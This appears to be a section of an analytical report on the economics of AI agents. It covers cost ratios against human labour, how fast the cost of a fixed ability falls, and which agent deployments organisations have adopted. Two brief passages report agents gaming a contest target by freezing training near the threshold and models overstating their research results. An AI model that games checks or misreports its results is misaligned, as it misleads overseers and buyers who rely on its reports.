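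METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the price of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. An AI model estimated the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. After METR corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate, the estimate for recent records was about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

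Much of the human effort went into ideas that failed. The estimate also leaves out most of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about the problem. One contributor put this time at about 500 hours over the year, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. That is more than the average of 23 hours for the six records METR asked about, so the true human cost could be about twice as high.

METR then gave six models the contest's code as it stood in March 2026, when training took 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 graphics processors and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Random variation in training time made some changes look like improvements, so METR reran the promising ones at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no progress. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

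Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's rate, people would have charged about $3,750 for Opus's speed-up. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked some of them, including GPT-5.5's redesign of the software that loads the training data, but described the models' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Others were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target, including one that froze part of the model being trained once it had almost reached the required score.

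The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Expenditure horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

An agent is the better choice for fairly large budgets if people need $10,000 for each 1%, but it is hardly worth starting one if they need only $1,000.

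A sensible buyer would stop spending on the agent well before its expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speed-up for its first $500 and another 0.2% for the next $2,500. If a person would also have achieved 1.2% for $3,000, that is the agent's expenditure horizon. A person would have charged $2,500 for the first 1%, so the agent saved $2,000 on it. But the agent then spent $2,500 on the other 0.2%, which a person could have found for $500. The buyer does best to stop the agent at $500 and hire a person for the rest. METR calls the largest amount an agent can save in this way its "cost saving", and considers it a somewhat better measure of the agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon, though harder to estimate.

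Even free inference would have saved at most about 30% on most runs, because experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost. METR thinks the agents ran experiments wastefully because they had constant access to the processors. The human contributors usually worked on a single processor and spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records. Better agent software could lower the cost, but METR doubts that it would raise the agents' maximum speed-up or change their expenditure horizons dramatically.

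### Why agents can be cheap on tests and poor value in research

When a task has a reliable test, an agent can stop as soon as its work passes. The buyer can also limit the cost of failure, retry after an unlucky attempt and give the hardest tasks to a person. The cost of a typical success, which is low, then matters most.

On an open-ended problem, the buyer pays for further improvement, so the progress from extra spending matters more than the cost of the first success. In METR's test, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress for the newer models, but roughly doubled the progress for people. An agent can therefore start far ahead and still fall behind as the budget grows.

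Running the agent again doesn't solve this. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent quickly takes the fruit within its reach, and a second run of the same agent finds little left. People can reach higher, so earlier work by agents reduces what another agent can find much more than what people can find. The contest code already included some AI-written improvements, which probably made the agents look somewhat worse than they would have on code written only by people.

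NanoGPT is also an unusually favourable research problem for agents, because a single number measures progress and a training run takes less than two minutes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models the less routine problem of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method delivered 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5's delivered 2%, even though the experiments cost thousands of dollars. Both models overstated their results, so a buyer would also have had to pay for careful checking.

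Agents could still prove good value for research. These tests measure agents working alone, and a person using an agent may do better than either. The gap could also close as models improve. METR's measure only works while agents' returns diminish faster than people's. Once that stops, there may be no budget at which people catch up. METR notes that if this were true across AI research, many definitions would count the field as automated.

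### Week-long tasks

Horizons have grown considerably since the runs behind the 3% figure. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

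At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so Ord's hourly cost would rise only if the cost of a task at the horizon grew faster than that. A person paid $150 an hour costs $6,000 for a 40-hour task. If inference cost 3% as much, each success would cost about $180. The true figure could be much higher, but inference alone would cost as much as the person only if an attempt at a week-long task cost several times as much as even GPT-6 Astra's average failure on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0.

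The human figures are less certain for tasks this long. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The new set includes much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes the human completion times as estimates. The new set also includes more open-ended work, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents' horizons on real work may be lagging behind the benchmark trend, as Ord predicted, though not necessarily because of cost. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated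 one.

Inference prices probably don't explain much of this gap, because both companies run their own models and don't pay list prices. A more likely explanation is that real projects depend on background knowledge, cooperation with other people and goals that no test can fully measure. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. If that is the main cause of the gap, cheaper inference will do little to narrow it.

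## How fast the cost of a given ability falls

A cost ratio compares an agent with a person at one moment. To see how quickly an ability becomes cheaper, researchers track its fixed-capability cost, the lowest cost at a given date of reaching a set level of performance. They choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date and fit a trend to those prices. The prices stay flat for weeks or months, then drop when someone releases a cheaper model that reaches the score.

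### The cheapest way to reach a score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. On average, it fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles.

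Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could reach that score for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. They put the fall at 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is much faster than their average.

The rate depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. At first the cost falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), but two years later it falls by only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). If the rate slows steadily in between, an ability that costs $100 per task when it first appears will cost roughly $3 after one year and under 40 cents after two. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. The method may also contribute to the fast early decline,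 because when only one model has reached a score, its price counts as the cheapest even if the model is large and nobody has tried to make it economical.

In March 2025, Epoch AI, which also published Roodman and Bye's work, had found a much wider range of price declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The 900-fold figure is an annual rate calculated from just four models over seven months. Between May and December 2024, the price of matching GPT-4o on the science test fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The 9-fold figure is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a general-knowledge test, over 19 months. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

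That study followed the price of a token, so it didn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They fitted

log(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × (transformed score) + b₂ × (time in years),

so that e^(−b₂) is the factor by which the cost of a fixed score falls each year. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The annual fall was 5.3-fold for the science test and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half. This is the benchmark closest to an agent's work, and its data can't rule out that there was no fall at all.

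### Average prices fall more slowly

Economists often want the price of a typical product at constant quality rather than the lowest price. They estimate it with a hedonic index, a regression that separates the effect of a model's ability on its price from the effect of the date. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to models that people use more, and finds that the price of a token at constant quality fell about 70% a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) weights all listings equally and finds a fall of about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%.

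| Source | What it follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | Past three years | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Token price at constant quality, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.3-fold |
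| Zhu | Token price at constant quality, unweighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Both hedonic studies find that the price of an existing model hardly ever changes. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a model was on sale, and the changes that mattered were increases as often as cuts. Buyers therefore get the lower price only if they switch to a newer model, and a company that kept its agent on one model would have seen almost no fall in price.

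In Zhu's data, the average price of tokens on sale rose about 7% a year, and the quality-adjusted price fell only because the models became more capable. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and two small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The quality-adjusted price did not fall measurably between January and July 2026.

The difference between cheap and average models is too small to explain the gap between 13-fold and 1.7-fold. Zhu also found that the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of general ability fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The gap more likely arises because Roodman and Bye's method finds the cheapest model for each test, which may be a specialist that doesn't match an expensive model generally, while Zhu combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. The estimate also depends heavily on which models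 are included. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, Zhu's method gives a 7-fold fall, or over 20-fold when weighted by use.

An employer who needs an agent for one narrow, repetitive job can look for a specialized model, so the faster rates of cost decline are the better guide. An agent that has to read documents, write code and notice its own mistakes needs several abilities in one model, and the cost of that combination probably falls more slowly.

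### A recent comparison on agent tasks

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge and reasoning with agent tasks such as office work and programming, and records an average cost per task. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score in November 2026 at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had come out only in September, when it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of Fable's cost (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

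Sol's lower prices alone can account for the saving. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's launch prices, and its price for cached input is a tenth of Astra's. The same tokens would cost 10% to 20% as much on Sol, depending on how much cached input the agent rereads. OpenAI may have passed on lower costs, accepted a lower margin, or both.

Models with equal overall scores may perform differently on a particular job, and the dollar figures depend on the mix of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists that model at $1.67 per task on one version of the index. After a revision, the figure was $3.26, although token prices hadn't changed. Comparing the two figures would suggest that the cost of an ability had nearly doubled, when only the tests had changed. The 15% comparison avoids this problem because it uses the same version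 of the index for both models.

### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes by comparing how fast prices fall across all models with how fast they fall for open-weight models alone. Any company with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so the price should stay close to the cost of running the model. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, the difference probably comes from shrinking profit margins. They then divide the open-weight rate by the rate of hardware improvement, which they estimate cuts costs by 30% a year, and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

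The table applies this method to their published rates. The last three rows multiply to give the first, apart from rounding.

| Annual fall in cost | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Due to hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

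Algorithms are the largest cause in both columns. The share due to competition is much less certain, because the intervals around the two mathematics rates overlap. "Algorithms" here includes better training data, more efficient model designs and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output.

Much of the algorithmic gain comes from getting the same ability out of a smaller model. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, a model with GPT-3's score on a general-knowledge test cost $60 per million tokens in late 2021. By September 2024, a model that could match that score cost 8 cents, a 750-fold fall. The newer model had 3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. If the cost of a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, the smaller size accounts for a factor of 58, and hardware, more efficient serving and lower margins account for the remaining factor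 of 13.

Some of these causes could stop lowering prices. Competition reduces developers' margins, but margins can shrink only so far. If competition forces a developer to cut its price from five times its costs to 1.25 times, the price falls fourfold, and any further fall has to come from lower costs. Open-weight models will keep margins down only if companies continue to release good ones. In 2025, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If companies stopped releasing such models, the existing ones would still limit prices for today's abilities, but not for new ones.

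Smaller models have limits as well. Among the open models that Gundlach and colleagues studied, those that use all their parameters for every token stopped improving at an error rate of around 40% on the science questions. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, did better. But the researchers suspect that each expert has to be above a certain size, which would limit how far developers can divide a model.

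Hardware has improved steadily but slowly, and buyers may not get the full benefit while chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. If hardware were the only cause, costs would fall 1.4-fold a year, and an ability would take more than six years to become ten times cheaper. Costs may already be falling at close to that pace for the weakest models in Gundlach and colleagues' data. The cost of reaching those models' scores fell only 1.7-fold a year, compared with 31-fold for the strongest group.

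### Why bills rise while abilities get cheaper

Buyers rarely keep buying the same level of ability. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives costs for several OpenAI models on the same version of the index. In September 2026, a company paying $1.99 per task for GPT-5.6 Sol could switch to either of two models that were new that month. GPT-6 Sol scored one point higher and cost $1.05 per task, while GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher and cost $3.26.

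Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on each of their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, although each trend rests on only five to seven models. Newer models were larger and did more reasoning per question. When the researchers held cost constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller on mathematics and software.

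This seems to support Ord's concern that new abilities arrive at impractical prices. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Both can be right, because a research laboratory that always wants the best model may face high costs every year, while an insurer that needs an agent to process one type of claim can wait until a cheaper model is good enough.

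Greater use also adds to total spending. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. But twice as many people doing the same work would not offset a 13-fold fall in price. Most of the growth in spending probably comes from people giving agents more and longer tasks and choosing more capable models. Longer tasks can raise spending disproportionately because of rereading.

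Developers' spending is rising too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. A rising total is not evidence that any particular job has become more expensive for an agent to do.

### Leaked tests

If a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model can reach the required score without having the ability. Price estimates based on the cheapest model to reach that score are particularly vulnerable to this, because one cheap model trained on the answers can determine the estimate.

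Zhu looked for signs of leakage in ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. The test could cover nine of them, and on six, scores varied with a model's release date in a way its general ability didn't explain, as leakage would cause. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but made the estimated price decline much slower. The annual fall dropped from 59% to 32% with the simplest treatment of measurement error, and from 40% to 29% with the treatment Zhu had chosen in advance.

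The ranking stays the same because leakage can raise the scores of all newer models together. But the improvement from one generation to the next then looks larger than it was, and so does the fall in the price of a given ability. These figures are for Zhu's average prices and can't be used to correct Roodman and Bye's 13-fold estimate. They do suggest that estimates from public benchmarks are more likely to overstate how fast prices fall than to understate it.

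### Prices below cost

All these studies use the prices that developers charge, not what it costs them to run the models. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the fall was real when investors were covering AI companies' losses. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues, without giving cost data, that providers with spare capacity have to sell below marginal cost, so the decline may not last.

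A subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs only if it grows. If a developer went from charging twice its costs to charging half of them, that fourfold cut would still leave about 180-fold of the 725-fold fall on the science test to be explained by lower costs. Prices for open-weight models also suggest that most of the decline comes from lower costs, because the companies that host these models have less room to cut margins and their prices still fell more than fourfold a year.

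A subsidy has more effect on which uses are profitable today. If the developer in the example returned to charging twice its costs, prices would quadruple. Ordinary progress at 13-fold a year would offset that increase in six or seven months. At Zhu's slower rate, it would take nearly three years, and operators might shut down agents that had barely broken even in the meantime.

There is still little public evidence on margins. A company's total spending on computing, such as Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic, doesn't show what it earns on a particular model. Negotiated discounts add to the uncertainty. If they have grown, large customers' prices have fallen faster than list prices.

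A record of subscription fees can miss changes in the price of each task, because that price can change while the monthly fee stays the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models use fewer output tokens, so customers can do more within their usage limits. That lowers the price of each task for anyone who regularly reaches the limit. A company that wanted to reduce a subsidy could raise the price per task by tightening the limits.

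### From a test question to a finished task

The evidence is weakest for the price that matters most to someone deploying an agent, the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. Zhu tried to measure this price and could not establish that it had fallen. But the data were poor. Zhu applied one set of token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, and included only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's record of the cheapest options. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 13-fold figure.

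Even if inference for a given task does become 13 times cheaper each year, the cost of the finished work will not. Suppose an agent needs $100 of inference for a task and a person needs $10 worth of time to check the result. If the checking cost stays the same, the total develops as follows:

| | Inference | Checking | Total | Fall from the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $100.00 | $10 | $110.00 | |
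| After one year | $7.69 | $10 | $17.69 | 84% |
| After two years | $0.59 | $10 | $10.59 | 40% |
| After three years | $0.05 | $10 | $10.05 | 5% |

In the first year, the price of inference largely determines whether this agent is worth using. By the third year, further drops in that price make almost no difference unless checking also becomes cheaper.

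## Which agents organisations have put to work

If the break-even condition is right, organisations should deploy agents first on work that is cheap to check and where a missed error does little harm. The best evidence on whether they have done so comes from the companies that sell models, because they can see what their customers send. However, each company sees only its own customers and gains from showing that use is wide and growing.

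### What customers hand over

Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report sampled one million transcripts from business customers who had built Claude into their own software and paid by the token. It matched each transcript to a list of tasks from American occupations. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 44% of the sample, and office and administrative tasks came second at about 10%. In a separate grouping by type of request, marketing, business and journalistic writing accounted for 4.7%. In 77% of transcripts, the customer delegated the task instead of working through it with the model.

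Each transcript was a single prompt and reply, so the sample mixes agents with simpler software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied agents directly through 998,481 of their tool calls, all made by customers' agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked like irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

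This roughly matches the predicted pattern, with half the activity in a field where testing costs little and very few irreversible actions. But Claude did the classifying, and manual checks found that it sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a rate per action. If those actions were spread randomly across runs of 100 tool calls, 55% of the runs would contain at least one. They are probably concentrated in a few kinds of work, but the figure doesn't mean that 99% of agents' jobs are safe to run unsupervised.

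Counting tool calls also exaggerates coding's lead. Suppose a software job takes 100 calls and a customer's enquiry takes five. If software makes up 50% of calls and customer service 3%, agents handle more enquiries than software jobs. Anthropic acknowledges this bias. Its data show where agents make the most calls, but not where organisations first deployed them or how many have done so.

Coding has kept its lead in volume. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index found that use was still concentrated in a few tasks, mostly related to coding, and iAfrica reports that the ten most common tasks made up almost a third of business traffic. Anthropic has since found that the share of projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with coding-agent activity more than doubled from late 2025.

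Agents are also spreading to other work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). Its number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. All the researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors.

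### How much buyers respond to price

Anthropic's September 2025 report also found that, across broad occupational groups, customers used Claude more for the types of task that cost more. Computing tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks but made up far more of the traffic. Across all the groups, a 1% higher cost went with about 3% more use.

Expensive tasks may be more valuable, so Anthropic then compared individual tasks while controlling for the type of occupation and the way people worked with Claude. A 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use, so a task that cost 10% less would be used only about 3% more. Anthropic concluded that the model's ability, the ease of deployment and the value of the work matter more than cost.

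*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker response on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It compared each model's total use with the price customers actually paid for its tokens, after caching. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. The researchers worked at OpenRouter and at a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. The table shows some of their examples, with use converted from a logarithmic scale.

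| Model | Price paid per million tokens | Use, relative to Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | $0.39 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 0.0002 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but people used it more. Qwen 2 7B was the cheapest of the five models, but people hardly used it. Cost per successful task would explain both results if Sonnet succeeded much more often and Qwen usually failed, but the study doesn't measure success.

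Forecasters can't use either slope to predict the effect of a general fall in prices. If inference became 13 times cheaper in a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found for a fixed level of ability, Anthropic's slope implies that use would about double, and OpenRouter's implies that it would rise by 13 to 19%. In both cases spending would fall by a factor of six or more, but actual spending has risen steeply. Better models and new users may explain most of the rise, but the slopes probably also understate the effect of price.

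Better models cost more. If a developer improves a model and doubles its price, use may rise even though every customer would have preferred the old price. Comparisons between tasks have a similar problem. In Anthropic's data, a task's cost varies with the number of tokens it needs, and long tasks are often more complex and more valuable. The controls remove only part of that difference.

The data also leave out tasks that cost more than they are worth to the customer, which matter most for the order of deployment. A task that costs $10 and is worth $8 doesn't appear in the records, but if its cost falls to $7, it may appear and grow quickly. A task that costs 50 cents and is worth $50 is already in the data, and a 10% discount hardly changes its use. A sample made up mostly of tasks worth far more than they cost will show a weak response to price, even if price determines when each new use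 begins. Anthropic limits its conclusion to the tasks its customers already use Claude for.

The OpenRouter data include one example of a price falling to zero. For most of the period, programming often made up more than 80% of the use of xAI's models. In late November 2025, when xAI gave a model away through some consumer applications, the mix broadened to include much more roleplay, academic and general technology use. Aubakirova and colleagues think the offer brought in many people who weren't developers. The model became free and reached the new applications at the same time, so either could have caused the change. Still, the example is a reason not to conclude that price has little effect on what people use models for.

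OpenRouter's data also misses companies that buy directly from model developers or run models on their own hardware, and a large share of its traffic is roleplay, which has little to do with autonomous work.

### Agents at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI presumably don't pay for the agents they use, and the company pays only what it costs to run its models. How these researchers use agents therefore gives some idea of what limits use when the list price doesn't.

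OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second report under the same main title in November. In mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at list prices. By October, the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, a person's eight-hour workday costs $1,200, half what an outside buyer would have paid for the median researcher's agents in October.

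Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values use at list prices, so some of the growth he reports may come from a move to more expensive models. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Research acceleration*, guesses that a jump in late July came from access to a stronger model. The number of tasks has probably grown more slowly than the dollar value of use.

OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at the company, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents build the product they were asked about.

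Even with so much inference available, agents' success varied widely. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If the attempts cost the same and retries were independent, a success would take an average of 1.3 attempts for monitoring and four for serving code. Cheaper inference would reduce the cost of both, but serving code would still cost about three times as much per success, not counting the time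 people spend reviewing failed attempts.

Researchers' use of agents partly follows this difference. Between January and August, use for monitoring and technical help grew notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

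This suggests that nearly free inference would not be enough for agents to take over AI research, at least with the models of 2026. But researchers at OpenAI still have limited computing power, so inference isn't free for them. An agent's experiments may also use far more computing power than generating its tokens does, as they did in METR's speedrun test.

Anthropic's internal figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's because they include work that OpenAI wouldn't count as unaided. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

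### What surveys of organisations add

Surveys of the people who build agents can show why companies limit them or keep a person involved, which usage records don't. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 detailed case studies. Of the agents in use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Practitioners named reliability as the main obstacle, especially the difficulty of ensuring that an agent's work was correct.

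If each step adds 2,000 tokens and nothing is cached, a ten-step run uses 110,000 input tokens, which cost 55 cents at $5 per million. If a person paid $75 an hour then spends ten minutes checking the result, that adds $12.50. Even free inference would save the buyer less than 5% of the total. For most of these agents, cutting the number of human checks in half would therefore be worth far more than a model at half the price.

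Like the usage records, though, the survey is unlikely to cover agents that were never built because they would have been too expensive. It also predates the large gains in time horizons during 2026. If agents were reliable for at most ten steps in 2025, that limit could be a hundred today, which would raise the uncached inference cost to about $50 and make inference a larger share of the total cost.

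In Anthropic's records from its own coding agent, Claude Code, people appear to extend these limits gradually. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for trouble, which takes less time per action.

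The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers from this that its models could already have worked alone for longer than people let them. If users are waiting until they trust the agent, lower token prices would do little to make them let it work alone for longer.

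Some uses in these records are not profitable. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, asked about AI in general, so the figure for agents could be higher or lower. Companies may be running many agents as experiments, before they know whether the full cost is lower than the alternative's.

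### Three uses with different losses

Software is the clearest example of work that is easy to check. Programmers can run tests and compare the old and new versions before release, and they can usually restore the old version if a change turns out to be wrong. Some coding agents do riskier work, however. Anthropic found agents deploying fixes to live web applications and gave that work one of the higher average risk scores, 3.6 out of 10.

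In customer service, most enquiries are short and a wrong answer usually costs little. Suppose a person handles an enquiry for $5, while an agent does it for 50 cents but gets one in ten wrong, and each error costs $10 in refunds and repeat calls. The agent's full cost then averages $1.50 per enquiry. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each answer at $30 an hour would add $1, which equals the average cost of errors per enquiry, so review would save nothing even if it caught every error. Making inference ten times cheaper would reduce the full cost to $1.05, and halving the error rate would reduce it to $1.00. The price of inference matters much more here than in work where someone reviews every result.

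We would therefore expect organisations to have deployed customer-service agents early and with little supervision. Anthropic's data is consistent with little supervision, since its examples of high autonomy include agents that sort customer-service requests. Early deployment is harder to confirm, because customer service makes up only a few per cent of the tool calls in the data. Short tasks add few calls to that total. Companies with millions of simple enquiries also have the most to gain from a cheap model, so some of them may have chosen a supplier other than Anthropic.

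Customer service tasks also vary in risk. An agent that gives the wrong opening hours does less damage than one that closes the wrong bank account. Companies can let agents handle only low-risk enquiries. This could work if an agent is fully dependable on some tasks, as one model was on nearly half of those set by Li, Ko and colleagues. A company would have to find out which tasks its own agent is dependable on.

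Medical treatment should come late in the predicted order, but a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026 lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how the review changes:

| Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
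| 101st to 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This makes a serious mistake less likely and probably explains why a medical use could start this early. Reviewing a prescription after the patient has received it would be much harder to defend if the drug could cause immediate harm.

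The early stages also give evidence about the error rate. If the physicians find no mistakes among the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. After 500 without a mistake, the limit falls to 0.6%. But this would be weak evidence about rare harms. If one patient in 10,000 had a dangerous reaction that a doctor would have foreseen, the first 500 would have only a 5% chance of including such a case.

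Most of the saving comes from sampling. If a review takes a physician three minutes at $150 an hour, it adds $7.50 per patient. Checking one prescription in twenty would reduce that to 38 cents. The second stage saves little of the physician's time but lets patients receive their prescriptions without waiting. Cheaper tokens would not have let the company skip any of these stages, because the schedule depends on the number of patients.

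### Why software came first

Coding may lead because code is easy to check, but Anthropic offers three other possible reasons: its model is especially good at coding, developers adopt new tools quickly and tell each other about them, and an individual developer can often start without a complicated approval process. Any of the four reasons would produce much the same usage records.

The explanation that models are better at coding is the hardest to separate from the low cost of checking code. A great deal of code is available for training, and model developers can also have a model attempt programming problems and use automatic tests to reward the solutions that work. Automatic tests therefore make the model better at coding before deployment and reduce the cost of reviewing its work afterwards. If coding agents succeed more often than legal agents, part of the reason may be that software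 is easier to test.

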